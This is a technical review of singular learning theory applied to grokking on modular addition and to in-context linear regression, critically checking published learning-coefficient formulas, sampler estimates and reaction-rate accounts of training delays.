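Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated a higher λ for memorizing networks than for generalizing ones, but they had no exact values to check their estimates against. Cullen and colleagues derive exact values for a two-layer network with squared activations, a kind of network that Gromov had shown can grok. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with higher λ to a generalizing solution with lower λ. Taken at face value, however, their formulas give the memorizing solution the lower λ.

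### The network as a sum of terms

For a pair (a, b), the network's input is a list of 2p numbers, all zero except for a 1 at position a in the first half and a 1 at position b in the second half. Each hidden neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. It adds the two input weights that the pair selects, squares the sum, multiplies the square by each output weight, and adds the result to the matching output. The loss is the squared error against a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Cullen and colleagues first subtract each output's average over the examples, so that fitting a constant does not reduce the loss.

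Squaring a neuron's weighted sum gives products of pairs of its input weights, which form a symmetric table with 2p rows and 2p columns. The neuron adds this table to each output, scaled by that output's weight. A network with K neurons is therefore a sum of K such terms. Weights that give the same sum compute the same function, so λ depends only on how the sum changes with the weights.

A neuron has 3p weights, but its term can change in only 3p − 1 independent ways. Doubling all its input weights quadruples the square, and dividing its output weights by four cancels the change. If the K terms vary independently, their sum can change in K(3p − 1) independent ways. This count stops growing once the network can produce every possible set of p tables.

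Near a typical solution, the reachable sums form a smooth surface of dimension K(3p − 1). The loss there is a squared distance from the correct sum, and in suitable coordinates on the surface it is a sum of K(3p − 1) squares. Each square adds 1/2 to λ, and changes in the weights that leave the sum alone add nothing. For a generic solution, then,

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

Cullen and colleagues also analyze a smaller network with four inputs, two neurons and one output, plus a bias for each neuron and a constant, for a total of 13 parameters. Here λ is 5, so ten directions change the function. The other three are flat. Two of them each rescale one neuron, and the third mixes the two neurons. With several outputs this mixing is generally impossible, because each neuron has its own pattern of output weights.

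### Frozen features

To describe memorization, Cullen and colleagues borrow an account of early training from *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. The output layer learns first, fitting the training labels using the hidden neurons' nearly random responses, while the input weights hardly change.

Suppose the input weights do not change at all. Each neuron then supplies a fixed column of numbers, its response to every example, and each output is a weighted sum of these columns. This is ordinary linear regression, in which the loss is quadratic in the output weights. A change in those weights goes unnoticed only if the columns are linearly dependent. If l is the dimension of the space that such random columns can fill, then K of them almost surely span min(l, K) dimensions. Each of the p outputs has its own weights, so

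λ = ½p · min(l, K)

For squared activations, Cullen and colleagues only bound l, between 2p − 1 and p(2p − 1). When K is much smaller than p², they place λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For this task, we can show that l equals the number of examples, because combinations of neuron responses can single out any example. A neuron with weight 1 for a = i, weight 1 for b = j, and zero elsewhere responds with 4 to the pair (i, j) and with 1 to every other pair with i first or j second. Subtracting the responses of one neuron that detects only a = i and another that detects only b = j leaves 2 at (i, j) and zero everywhere else. With more examples than neurons, λ is therefore ½pK, the upper end of the range.

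### The order comes out reversed

Cullen and colleagues train their standard network, which has p = 53 and K = 1,024, on 40 percent of the 2,809 pairs, or about 1,120.

| Solution | Formula | Directions that raise the loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, with frozen input weights | ½pK | 54,272 | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, generic | ½K(3p − 1) | 161,792 | 80,896 |

The generalizing solution has about three times the λ of the memorizing one. Changing p or K would not remove this gap, because the ratio is (3p − 1)/p whenever there are more examples than neurons. With equal losses and similar constants, the posterior would overwhelmingly favor memorizing.

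Cullen and colleagues allow for a generalizing solution that uses only some of its neurons by replacing K in the formula with the number in use. Each neuron in use adds 79 to λ, so the generalizing solution's λ would fall below 27,136 only if it used fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 neurons. They conclude from experiments with different widths that a wide network is not simply a small network's solution with redundant neurons added. This conclusion does not suggest that the generalizing solution uses so few neurons.

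Unused neurons may also add to λ. If a neuron's output weights are all zero but its input weights are not, changing any of the p output weights still changes the outputs, so the neuron can add up to p/2, or 26.5. Kurumadani's bound is also p/2 for each surplus neuron, in the case where the target is zero and every neuron is surplus. If every unused neuron added this much, λ would be 27,136 plus 52.5 for each neuron in use, which would exceed the memorizing value however few neurons the solution used.

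### Why the two numbers are not comparable

The memorizing formula holds the input weights fixed, but the generalizing formula lets them vary. The theory compares regions of one parameter space, so the input weights must be allowed to vary for both solutions. In the full network, changing the input weights can also change the memorizing solution's function, and accounting for this can only raise its λ. The memorizing solution's λ is therefore at least 27,136.

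The generalizing formula is too high for a different reason. It assumes that every change in the tables of products changes the loss, but many of these changes have no effect on modular addition inputs. No input contains two 1s in the same half, so a table entry that pairs two different values of a, or two different values of b, never affects an output. At p = 53 this applies to 2,756 of the 5,671 independent entries in each table. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b also leaves every response unchanged, so a neuron contributes at most 3p − 2 directions, not 3p − 1.

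In their 13-weight example, with inputs spread over a sphere, Cullen and colleagues check that the inputs reveal all ten directions. For networks with p outputs, their theorem assumes this, but the assumption fails for their standard network. Over all 2,809 input pairs, that network produces 148,877 output values, and the squared error has one square for each. If the loss near a solution is a plain sum of squares, as the theorem requires, λ can be at most half that number, or about 74,400, but the formula gives 80,896.

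The limit is lower still on the training set, which is the distribution that Cullen and colleagues model. About 1,120 training pairs with 53 outputs each give roughly 59,500 squares, so λ is at most about 29,800. The memorizing solution's output weights alone account for 27,136, so its λ is between 27,136 and about 29,800. The generalizing solution has the same upper limit. The order is therefore no longer reversed when we count both solutions on the same data with all weights free.

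This still doesn't show that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. A wide network has far more weights than it needs to fit 59,500 numbers. At a typical perfect fit, all those numbers can vary independently, and λ is close to 29,800 whether or not the network generalizes. The generalizing solution can have a much lower λ only if its weights have a special structure.

The generic formula assumes that the terms are unrelated, which is probably false here. For squared activations and an odd modulus, *Provable Scaling Laws* proves that a neuron that learns independently of the others settles on a single frequency, so its input weights form one wave over a and one over b. At p = 53 there are 26 frequencies for 1,024 neurons, or about 39 neurons per frequency. The input weights of all neurons at one frequency are combinations of four fixed waves, a sine and a cosine for each input number.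 Their tables of products are therefore combinations of at most ten fixed tables, so the 39 tables cannot all be linearly independent.

Cullen and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that related terms can make the reachable dimension smaller than the formula gives. They say the formula is a reference value and does not classify all solutions. The correction is hard to calculate because directions that no longer change the function to first order may still change it to second order, and these also add to λ. According to Kurumadani, an earlier formula that held only at nonsingular points gave bounds for some three-layer networks that differed substantially from the known values. An exact λ for the Fourier solution in the full network would settle the order, but Cullen and colleagues' theorems do not provide one.

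### Measured values

We cannot determine the order from the estimates either. Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and the strength γ of the pull toward the trained weights, and the estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude. If the sampler were measuring λ, we would expect λ̂ to level off over some range of γ, but they found a steady log-linear relationship. They conclude that exact comparisons between theory and estimates are difficult. For the other experiments, they kept the sampler settings fixed and compared only how λ̂ changes.

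In those experiments, the λ̂ of the final network rises linearly with p at several widths, and linearly with K at several values of p. Cullen and colleagues present this as confirmation of ½K(3p − 1), but the confirmation is weak because the memorizing formula, ½pK, is also linear in both. The two formulas differ by a factor of about three, so telling them apart requires comparing absolute values. Half the total number of weights, 1.5pK, is also linear in both, and at p = 53 and K = 1,024 it is 81,408, within one percent of ½K(3p − 1). The experiment therefore shows that λ̂ grows in proportion to the size of the network.

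Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates, by contrast, hardly depended on the network's size. The proportional growth in the squared network is also hard to reconcile with the limit that the training data sets on λ. At p = 53, about 380 generic neurons are enough to reach that limit, and extra neurons should not raise λ further. If λ̂ keeps growing in proportion to K beyond that width, the growth must come from something other than λ.

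The sampler settings may be part of the reason. Each run had 100 burn-in steps and 600 recorded steps, with a step size of 0.0001 and a pull of strength γ = 5. In a direction where only the pull restrains the weights, the sampler needs about 4,000 steps to spread out fully. The runs are therefore too short for gently curved directions to contribute their full share, and how much each one contributes depends on how sharply it curves.

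### The estimate during training

Cullen and colleagues' most useful result is how λ̂ changes during training. In a typical run, with a learning rate of 0.0001, λ̂ follows the validation loss closely. Across 100 random seeds, λ̂ rises to a peak and then falls as validation accuracy climbs. The curves are similar for other values of p and for other widths, learning rates and weight decays.

The estimate λ̂ falls, as the theory predicts when two solutions have nearly equal training loss. Because the seeds agree, this fall is much better established than the single curves from the hackathon and the student project. However, λ̂ depends on more than λ. A shrinking weight norm or a less steep loss could lower λ̂ without changing the number of flat directions.

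To see how far steepness explains the curve, Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions. They estimated it by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector, taking the dot product of the result with the same vector, and averaging over 100 such vectors. This avoids computing the full matrix, which would have more than 26 billion entries for their standard network.

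The trace can change when λ does not. A direction in which the loss rises as a·u² adds 2a to the trace, so halving a halves that contribution but leaves λ the same. Rescaling a neuron's input weights and adjusting its output weights to keep the function the same also changes the trace but not λ. Away from a minimum, positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the trace. For example, the Hessian of x² − y² has trace zero, although the surface is not flat.

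In the experiment, λ̂ and the trace agreed until the network generalized, then diverged. Before generalization, λ̂ gives little information beyond average curvature. The short sampling runs would produce this agreement by themselves. In gently curved directions, 700 steps spread the weights by about the same small amount whatever the curvature, so the average rise in loss is proportional to the trace. With these settings, λ̂ would be roughly 0.6 times the trace. This doesn't explain the divergence after generalization, so the later part of the λ̂ curve reflects something that average curvature misses. Comparing the curves cannot show whether this is the degeneracy that λ measures. A longer sampling run on the same checkpoints would help test whether the settings caused the earlier agreement. If they did, λ̂ should diverge from the trace earlier in training.

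### Learning rate and the length of the delay

Cullen and colleagues measure the severity of grokking as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over all epochs. A network that memorizes almost at once and generalizes halfway through training scores close to 0.5. A network that ends with validation accuracy below 95 percent scores zero.

The score falls markedly as the learning rate rises, at several values of weight decay. The peak in λ̂ is also lower at higher learning rates. Cullen and colleagues suggest that large steps steer the network away from steep regions with high λ, so that it spends less time memorizing. They call this an interpretation and say they have not derived it from the theory.

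Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Larger steps cover the same path in fewer passes, which shortens the delay and lowers the score even if the network visits the same solutions. Speed alone would make the peak in λ̂ briefer but not lower, unless the peak fell between two checkpoints, which were 100 passes apart. The lower peak is therefore better evidence of a different path than the shorter delay is. High learning rates can also keep a network from generalizing at all, and the scoring rule gives such a run zero, the same score as a run with no delay.

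### What moves the network

The theorems give λ at particular solutions under specified assumptions, and the experiments measure λ̂ during training. Neither explains why SGD leaves the memorizing solution. Cullen and colleagues say that how to fully connect the posterior to SGD remains an open question. They rely on work by Mandt and colleagues, who show that SGD with a constant step size often behaves like sampling from a tempered posterior, because its random batches act as noise.

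That approximation is doubtful for a network that has memorized its training set, which is the case that matters here. Cullen and colleagues derive the posterior in their appendix by treating SGD's noise as constant, but the noise vanishes when every example's gradient is zero, as at the frozen 5-gon. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly is close to that state, so it has little noise left to move it toward regions of larger volume.

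*Provable Scaling Laws* offers an explanation that does not use λ. After the output layer fits the labels, weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. The remaining error produces a gradient in the hidden layer that points toward useful features. Under the paper's assumptions, this gradient is proportional to the strength of the weight decay when that is small. At first, each neuron moves independently toward a single frequency. Later, the neurons influence one another, and the gradient shifts toward the frequencies that are still missing. In an experiment with modulus 71, 2,048 neurons and 40 percent of the pairs, with results averaged over 15 seeds, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Weight decay is not necessary in every setup, since Gromov's network grokked without it.

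If this account is right, the memorizing state is a minimum only with respect to the output weights, and training keeps moving the input weights down a shallow slope. The free-energy comparison does not apply here, because it assumes that both solutions are local minima of the full network. Measuring the gradient on the input weights during the plateau, with the weight-decay term included, would test this. If the gradient stayed clearly above zero, the network would still be moving slowly and would not have settled in a solution.

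## Modular addition: does the free-energy gap predict when the network switches?

If the generalizing solution has the lower free energy, a network trained on modular addition should end up there, but that doesn't tell us how long it stays in the memorizing solution first. Lakkapragada proposed that the size of the free-energy drop also determines this delay. He took the idea from chemistry, where reaction-rate theory predicts how long molecules take to change from one state to another.

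### Waiting times depend on the barrier

Picture a particle in a valley, with a mountain pass between it and a second valley. Random kicks push the particle around, and occasionally several of them push it uphill in succession and carry it over the pass. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long this takes on average:

waiting time ≈ prefactor × exp(ΔU / T)

Here ΔU, the barrier, is the height of the pass above the floor of the first valley, and T is the temperature, which measures the strength of the kicks. The textbook *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that only the barrier height enters the exponential. Friction and the curvatures of the valley and the pass affect the prefactor. The exponential is about 22,000 for a barrier of 10T and about 163,000 for a barrier of 12T.

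The formula does not include the depth of the second valley, which affects only the return trip because a particle in a deeper valley has a higher barrier to climb on the way back. The difference between the two floors therefore determines where the particle spends most of its time in the long run. Comparing two solutions' free energies likewise shows which one is favored in the long run, but predicting the delay also requires the height of the pass between them.

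### Lakkapragada's test on modular addition

Lakkapragada's hypothesis is that

time to grok ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF), with ΔF = F(memorizing) − F(generalizing)

where β_eff is an inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate (the SGD step size) and the batch size. The formula has the difference between the endpoints where Kramers has the barrier. It could still work if the barrier happened to vary in step with that difference, but reaction-rate theory gives no general reason to expect this. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

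He trained 500 networks with Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture at p = 53, using 40 percent of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. For these he estimated λ̂ before and after the switch, computed ΔF, and plotted the logarithm of the time to grok against it. The fitted line slopes downward, with a low R² (the share of the variation the line explains). He considers this consistent with his hypothesis.

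However, the signs do not match. By his definition, ΔF is positive if the free energy falls when the network generalizes, yet he states that it is negative. His formula predicts an upward slope under either convention, because β_eff is positive. In words, his hypothesis is that the waiting time grows exponentially with the decrease in free energy. The downward slope fits this verbal version only if he plotted ΔF as negative. If he plotted it as positive, larger drops in free energy went with shorter waits.

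The low R² is also hard to interpret. With about 1,124 training pairs, log n is about 7, so an error of 1 in either λ̂ changes ΔF by 7. A difference of 0.01 in training loss changes ΔF by 11. Such random errors flatten the fitted line and lower R², even if the true relationship is exact.

The kicks are also random, so waiting times would have differed even if all 168 networks had faced the same barrier. For a simple escape over one barrier, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.28, or a factor of 3.6. A low R² therefore doesn't refute a reaction-rate account.

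Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok may also have distorted the result. If some of them would have grokked with more training, the analysis excludes the longest waits. A better analysis would include all 332 and treat the wait for each as at least the length of the run.

### The same test on the toy model of superposition

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 iterations. Because one of these runs can make several transitions, he needed a rule for finding them. He smoothed the loss curve over about ten steps and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10 percent of its total decrease. The fitted line sloped upward with this rule, but downward with a simpler rule that did not smooth the curve. He rightly calls the experiment inconclusive, since the sign of the slope depends on the detection rule.

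In any case, the theory may not apply to this model. A run that slows down near a saddle has a downhill way out, so it has no barrier to cross.

### A random walk among zero-loss solutions

*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) gives a different thermodynamic account, modeling training as Langevin dynamics. The parameter settings at which a large network fits its training data perfectly form a connected set with narrow and wide parts. Kozyrev assumes that the generalizing algorithm lies in a wide part. While the network memorizes, the gradient pushes it steadily in one direction, so it moves a distance proportional to the number of steps. Once the training loss is zero, only noise moves the network, so it follows a random walk and covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

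If the two distances are similar, the time to grok is the square of the time to memorize. Kozyrev compares this with Power and colleagues' experiments, in which a network memorized in about 10³ steps and generalized in about 10⁶.

The numbers match, but the match depends on an unstated ratio between two step lengths. If a descent step covers a distance a and a noise step covers b, the time to grok is (a/b)² times the square of the memorizing time. The prediction of 10⁶ holds only if a = b, and would be 9 × 10⁶ if noise steps were a third as long as descent steps. A stronger test would use many networks with different memorizing times and check whether the time to grok rises as the square of the memorizing time.

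The square-root rule is also uncertain. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted power laws to how far the weights of trained networks move as training continues. The distance grew as the number of steps to the power 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models, and to the power 0.004 or less in three image classifiers. With a power of 0.33, Kozyrev's argument would predict about 10⁹ steps.

Kozyrev also explains why more training data shortens the delay, using Eyring's formula from chemistry. In this formula, the rate depends on the free energy of the transition state, which is the barrier missing from Lakkapragada's hypothesis. Each additional training example rules out some of the zero-loss solutions. If every example removes the same fraction of their volume, the starting region's free energy rises steadily, the barrier shrinks, and the time to grok falls exponentially.

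Kozyrev cites Power and colleagues' observation of such an exponential fall. A larger survey fits a different curve. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations on modular arithmetic and fitted

time to grok ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

with an R² of 0.73. Under this power law, doubling the data always makes grokking about four times faster. Under an exponential law, if going from 20 to 40 percent of the pairs made it four times faster, going from 40 to 80 percent would make it 16 times faster. The fit leaves enough scatter that it does not rule out Kozyrev's curve.

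The exponent for the learning rate is harder to reconcile with a random walk. If each noise step is proportional to the learning rate, the time to cover a given distance scales as the learning rate to the power −2. For a steady drift, the exponent is −1. Kataria's exponent of −0.50 implies a weaker dependence than either. The weights in these networks shrank steadily during the transition, which suggests that weight decay was pulling them in one direction, and it can do this without noise.

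### Is there a barrier?

Kozyrev attributes the delay to an entropy barrier: the network must pass through a region with few zero-loss parameter settings. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* tested for such a barrier directly by sampling transformers on arithmetic tasks to measure how much parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. It found none between memorizing and generalizing. In this account, memorization resembles cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass, and generalization resembles the slow relaxation of that glass.

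According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), networks trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) stay in the memorizing region for a long time, although the generalizing region is accessible and much larger. This finding agrees with the free-energy account on the direction of the switch, from memorizing to generalizing. But if no barrier separates the two regions, neither the size of the free-energy gap nor reaction-rate theory explains the delay.

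The sampling describes each network only by its training loss and test accuracy. There may be many settings with intermediate accuracy that a memorizing network can reach only by a long detour, and the counts would not reveal this barrier.

### The learning rate can change the solution

The optimizer affects which solution the network adopts as well as when it switches. In the modulus-127 experiment from *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, the same network trained with Adam on the same pairs reached the Fourier solution at the two lower learning rates and a memorizing one at the highest.

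In the paper's explanation, each hidden neuron climbs an energy function that measures how strongly its responses correlate with the labels, and each peak of this function is a feature the neuron can learn. When there are enough training pairs, on the order of p log p, the Fourier features remain peaks. Near that boundary, memorizing peaks can also exist. A small learning rate keeps a neuron on the slope that leads to a Fourier feature, while a large one can carry it to a memorizing peak with much higher energy. In runs near the boundary at moduli 23, 71 and 127, averaged over 15 random seeds, networks trained with small learning rates also tended to generalize more often.

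One could defend the free-energy account by treating a higher learning rate as a higher temperature, which has the same effect as giving the posterior fewer examples. If the losses are equal and the generalizing solution has the lower λ, its advantage of Δλ log n then shrinks but doesn't change sign. The preference would reverse only if the constant terms favored memorizing.

### Noise from batches and noise from a sampler

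All these thermodynamic arguments need a temperature, and SGD does not strictly have one. Langevin dynamics has a simple formula for its long-run distribution because its noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) stresses that SGD's batch noise differs between directions and changes as the parameters move. Researchers have justified approximating small-step SGD by a continuous process, but the noise in that process is still uneven.

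Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared the two kinds of noise. They trained many identical networks with SGD on a simple two-dimensional classification task, drew posterior samples with SGLD, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favored one cluster more than the sampler did. After a correction for how easily SGD reaches each region, the two distributions almost agreed. They chose the correction's length scale to best match the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The task was also far simpler than modular addition.

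Training time matters too. *Phase Transitions in Attention* points out that the result depends on whether we take the limit of zero noise or infinite training time first. If we remove the noise first, the network stays in whichever valley it entered. If we train forever first, it ends up where the posterior predicts. A real run has little noise and limited time, so it may be closer to the first case.

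### What a proper timing test needs

Testing the reaction-rate account requires measuring the barrier independently of the waiting times, varying the noise, and keeping the starting and final solutions fixed. The closest attempt is Ersoy and Wiesner's *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which used a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters. The network had to learn two patterns, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, with a penalty on large weights. In networks of at least three layers, this penalty creates a barrier, so a network that has not learned the weaker pattern can get stuck.

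They deliberately trapped networks by training them under a strong penalty and then reducing the penalty to 0.32. The trapped networks took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the second pattern, while networks with random initial weights took about ten. They measured the escape time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 random seeds each. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991.

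Kramers' formula predicts a straight line, but the fit here is less conclusive than it looks. Ersoy and Wiesner measure time in passes through the data. Smaller steps need more passes to cover the same distance, so the time would rise in inverse proportion to the learning rate even without a barrier. At these five learning rates, this alone would give a straight-line fit with an R² of 0.91. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate, and counting steps, would separate the effect of step size from that of a barrier.

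The slope of the line also gives a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that they computed from the loss. They attribute the difference to curvature in the other directions of parameter space. But in their formula this correction is proportional to the temperature, so it changes the height of the line, not its slope.

The computed barrier also appears to be wrong. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the part of the penalized loss that depends on u, the learned amount of the weaker pattern, is ½(u − 0.8)² + 0.48u^(2/3).

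| State | u | Penalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 0 | 0.320 |
| Top of the barrier | 0.09 | 0.348 |
| Pattern learned | 0.34 | 0.340 |

This gives a barrier of 0.028, about a fifth of the measured value. It also makes the trapped state better than the learned state, which Ersoy and Wiesner describe as the global minimum.

For modular addition, the test could begin with one saved network that has memorized its training pairs. The experimenter would restart it many times with different batch sizes and record how many steps it takes to generalize. Separately, they would search for the path from the memorizing weights to the generalizing ones with the lowest peak loss, and measure how far that peak is above the starting loss. The slope of the logarithm of the waiting time against inverse temperature should equal this height. Weight decay has to count as part of the loss, because otherwise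 its steady pull could move the network even without noise. If the loss never rises along the best path, there is no barrier and reaction-rate theory does not apply.

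## In-context linear regression: a general rule that appears and then gives way

Partway through training, transformers trained on a family of small regression problems often follow a general rule that works on any problem in the family. Later they switch to a specialized rule that works only on the problems in their training data. Networks trained on modular addition go in the opposite order, memorizing first and finding the general rule later. In the regression experiments, the specialized rule has the lower training loss, so this is the unequal-loss case, in which the posterior should move from the simpler solution to the more accurate one as n grows.

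### Two rules for one prompt

Each training sequence has a hidden task t, a list of D numbers. The sequence consists of K pairs (x, y), where x is a list of D random numbers and y is the dot product of t and x plus random noise of variance σ². The transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each y after reading its x. It never sees t, so it has to infer t from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network learns the task from its input while its weights stay the same.

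The experimenter draws M tasks once from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, picked at random, with new x values and new noise. M is called the task diversity.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible predictor for two kinds of task distribution. With squared error, the best prediction of y uses the average of all the tasks that could have produced the earlier pairs, weighted by their probability, so it depends on which tasks the predictor treats as possible.

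If every task from the normal distribution is possible, the average is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are the earlier x values, Y lists the earlier y values, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, or ridge for short. If only the M training tasks are possible, the average is

t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²))

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, weights each training task by how well it fits the earlier pairs. In both cases the prediction is the dot product of t̂ and the new x.

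Suppose D is 1, σ² is 0.125, and the two training tasks are t = 0.5 and t = 2. The prompt contains only pairs with x = 1 and y = 1.

| Pairs seen | Ridge estimate of t | dMMSE estimate of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the hidden task is 0.5 and noise made the first y high, dMMSE is closer than ridge after one pair. If the hidden task is a new one, t = 1, ridge approaches it as the pairs accumulate, while dMMSE converges to a wrong value because 1 is not on its list.

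For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. As M grows, the training tasks fill the task space more densely and the two rules converge.

Ridge and dMMSE are both Bayesian, but they average over the tasks that could have generated a given prompt. The free-energy formula in singular learning theory instead concerns a posterior over the network's weights, where n is the number of training sequences, not the number of pairs in a prompt.

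### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on tasks with D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25, for many values of M. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks predicted almost exactly as dMMSE does and did poorly on new tasks. With many more tasks, their predictions came close to ridge's and they solved new tasks nearly as well as possible, but their training loss was higher than dMMSE would have given them.

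To find the boundary, they doubled the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. The extra training moved networks closer to dMMSE when M was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge when M was above it. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps.

The threshold varies with the setup. For a smaller transformer with four layers, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised its threshold, and weight decay lowered the larger network's threshold. As D increased from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose roughly in proportion, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks.

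A network trained above the threshold could be using a smoothed version of dMMSE that doesn't distinguish between its many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the dMMSE formula with a narrow distribution of tasks around it, with the width chosen to give the best results on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this smoothed rule.

### The temporary general rule

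Raventós and colleagues also followed their smaller networks during training. Below the threshold, the distance between a network's predictions and those of ridge regression first fell, then rose again as the network approached dMMSE. The training step at which this distance was smallest grew roughly as M to the power 0.47. Raventós and colleagues used these curves as evidence for a threshold and did not study the reversal itself.

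*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) reported that the general rule appears and then gives way, and called this forgetting. Carroll and colleagues credit the paper with the observation. It used the same regression problem and a transformer of the same size, and compared the loss on training tasks with the loss on new ones.

| Training tasks | Loss on new tasks during training | Rule at the end |
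|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never improves | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | improves somewhat, then worsens | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | reaches ridge's level, then worsens | between dMMSE and ridge |
| 4,096 and above | reaches ridge's level and stays there | ridge |

The effect appeared with several model sizes and learning rates, whether or not the learning rate changed during training. It was stronger for larger D. With 256 to 2,048 tasks, bigger networks forgot more.

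In the last two rows of this table, the boundary is at about 4,000 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues, using an eight-layer transformer of the same dimensions, put it above 16,000. The figures differ because the boundary is defined differently. A network trained on 8,000 tasks can have nearly the same loss as ridge and still drift slowly away from it as it trains on more sequences.

Panwar and colleagues speculated that the smooth normal distribution is simpler for networks than a long list of particular tasks, so they learn it first. That would explain why the general rule appears, but not why the network later stops using it.

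### Twenty-four networks side by side

Carroll and colleagues tried to explain both halves. They trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, on tasks with D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.125. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, except in one network with M = ∞, which got a new task in every sequence. All 24 began from the same random weights and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 new sequences. Each task list contained all the shorter ones, and the first task appeared in every network's training data.

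By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two, with their training loss still falling very slowly. For every task count from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. The network begins to move away from ridge at the step where this loss is lowest.

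| M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' training paths using their predictions rather than their weights. They recorded the 16 predictions a network makes on each of 512 sequences, all of which use the shared first task, to get a list of 8,192 numbers. They did this at about 2,200 points in each network's training and stacked the lists from all the networks into one table. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the lists vary most. Plotting the lists along two of these directions shows each training run as a curve.

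They left ridge and dMMSE out of the table and only afterwards marked where the two rules would lie in the plane. The second main direction turned out to line up with the difference between the two rules. With few tasks, a network's curve goes straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks M increases, the curve bends further toward ridge before turning to dMMSE, and with the most tasks it goes straight to ridge and stops there.

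Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this method can mislead, because even a random walk shows smooth bends and turning points when plotted this way. A bend toward ridge is therefore weak evidence by itself. They trust the bends because these coincide with the separately measured minimum of the loss on new tasks. The two directions together explain only 27.5 percent of the variation, and changing how often the analysis samples each run alters the curves.

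The second direction depends mostly on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence, which a rough calculation can explain. The signal in y has a variance of about 8 and the noise has 0.125, so each early pair carries about three bits of information about the task. Picking one task out of 128 takes seven bits, so dMMSE can usually identify the task after three pairs, whereas ridge needs about eight pairs to determine eight unknown numbers. Before the second pair, neither rule has much information about the task, and late in the sequence both have nearly all of it.

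### A tradeoff that shifts during training

Carroll and colleagues explain the three kinds of path by the difference between the two solutions in loss and in λ.

| M | dMMSE's loss compared with ridge's | dMMSE's λ compared with ridge's | Expected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower | lower | straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | lower | higher | ridge first, then dMMSE |
| High | slightly lower | much higher | ridge, with no departure before training ends |

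With few tasks, dMMSE has lower loss and is also less complex, because it only has to store a few lists of numbers, so the posterior never favors ridge. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the posterior favors ridge until the loss term outweighs the λ term. The switch should come later as the number of tasks M grows, because the gap in loss shrinks and the gap in λ widens. With many tasks, the switch would take more training than the network receives.

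Carroll and colleagues treat training steps as if they were sample size, as other work in this field does, and assume that the constant terms of the two free energies cancel. They list both assumptions as limitations and call their predictions qualitative.

The low-M row matters most for this argument. In the toy model of superposition, in nearly every pair of solutions, the one with the lower loss had the higher λ, so SGD's steps could hardly have contradicted the theory. Here, for the theory to hold, dMMSE must be simpler than ridge for some values of M and more complex for others, and the change must happen around the value of M at which the temporary ridge stage first appears. Measurements could easily have contradicted this prediction.

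### Measured losses and coefficients

The formulas for the two ideal rules give their losses directly, and the gap between these losses shrinks as M grows, as the account requires. The trained networks reach losses similar to those of the rules they imitate.

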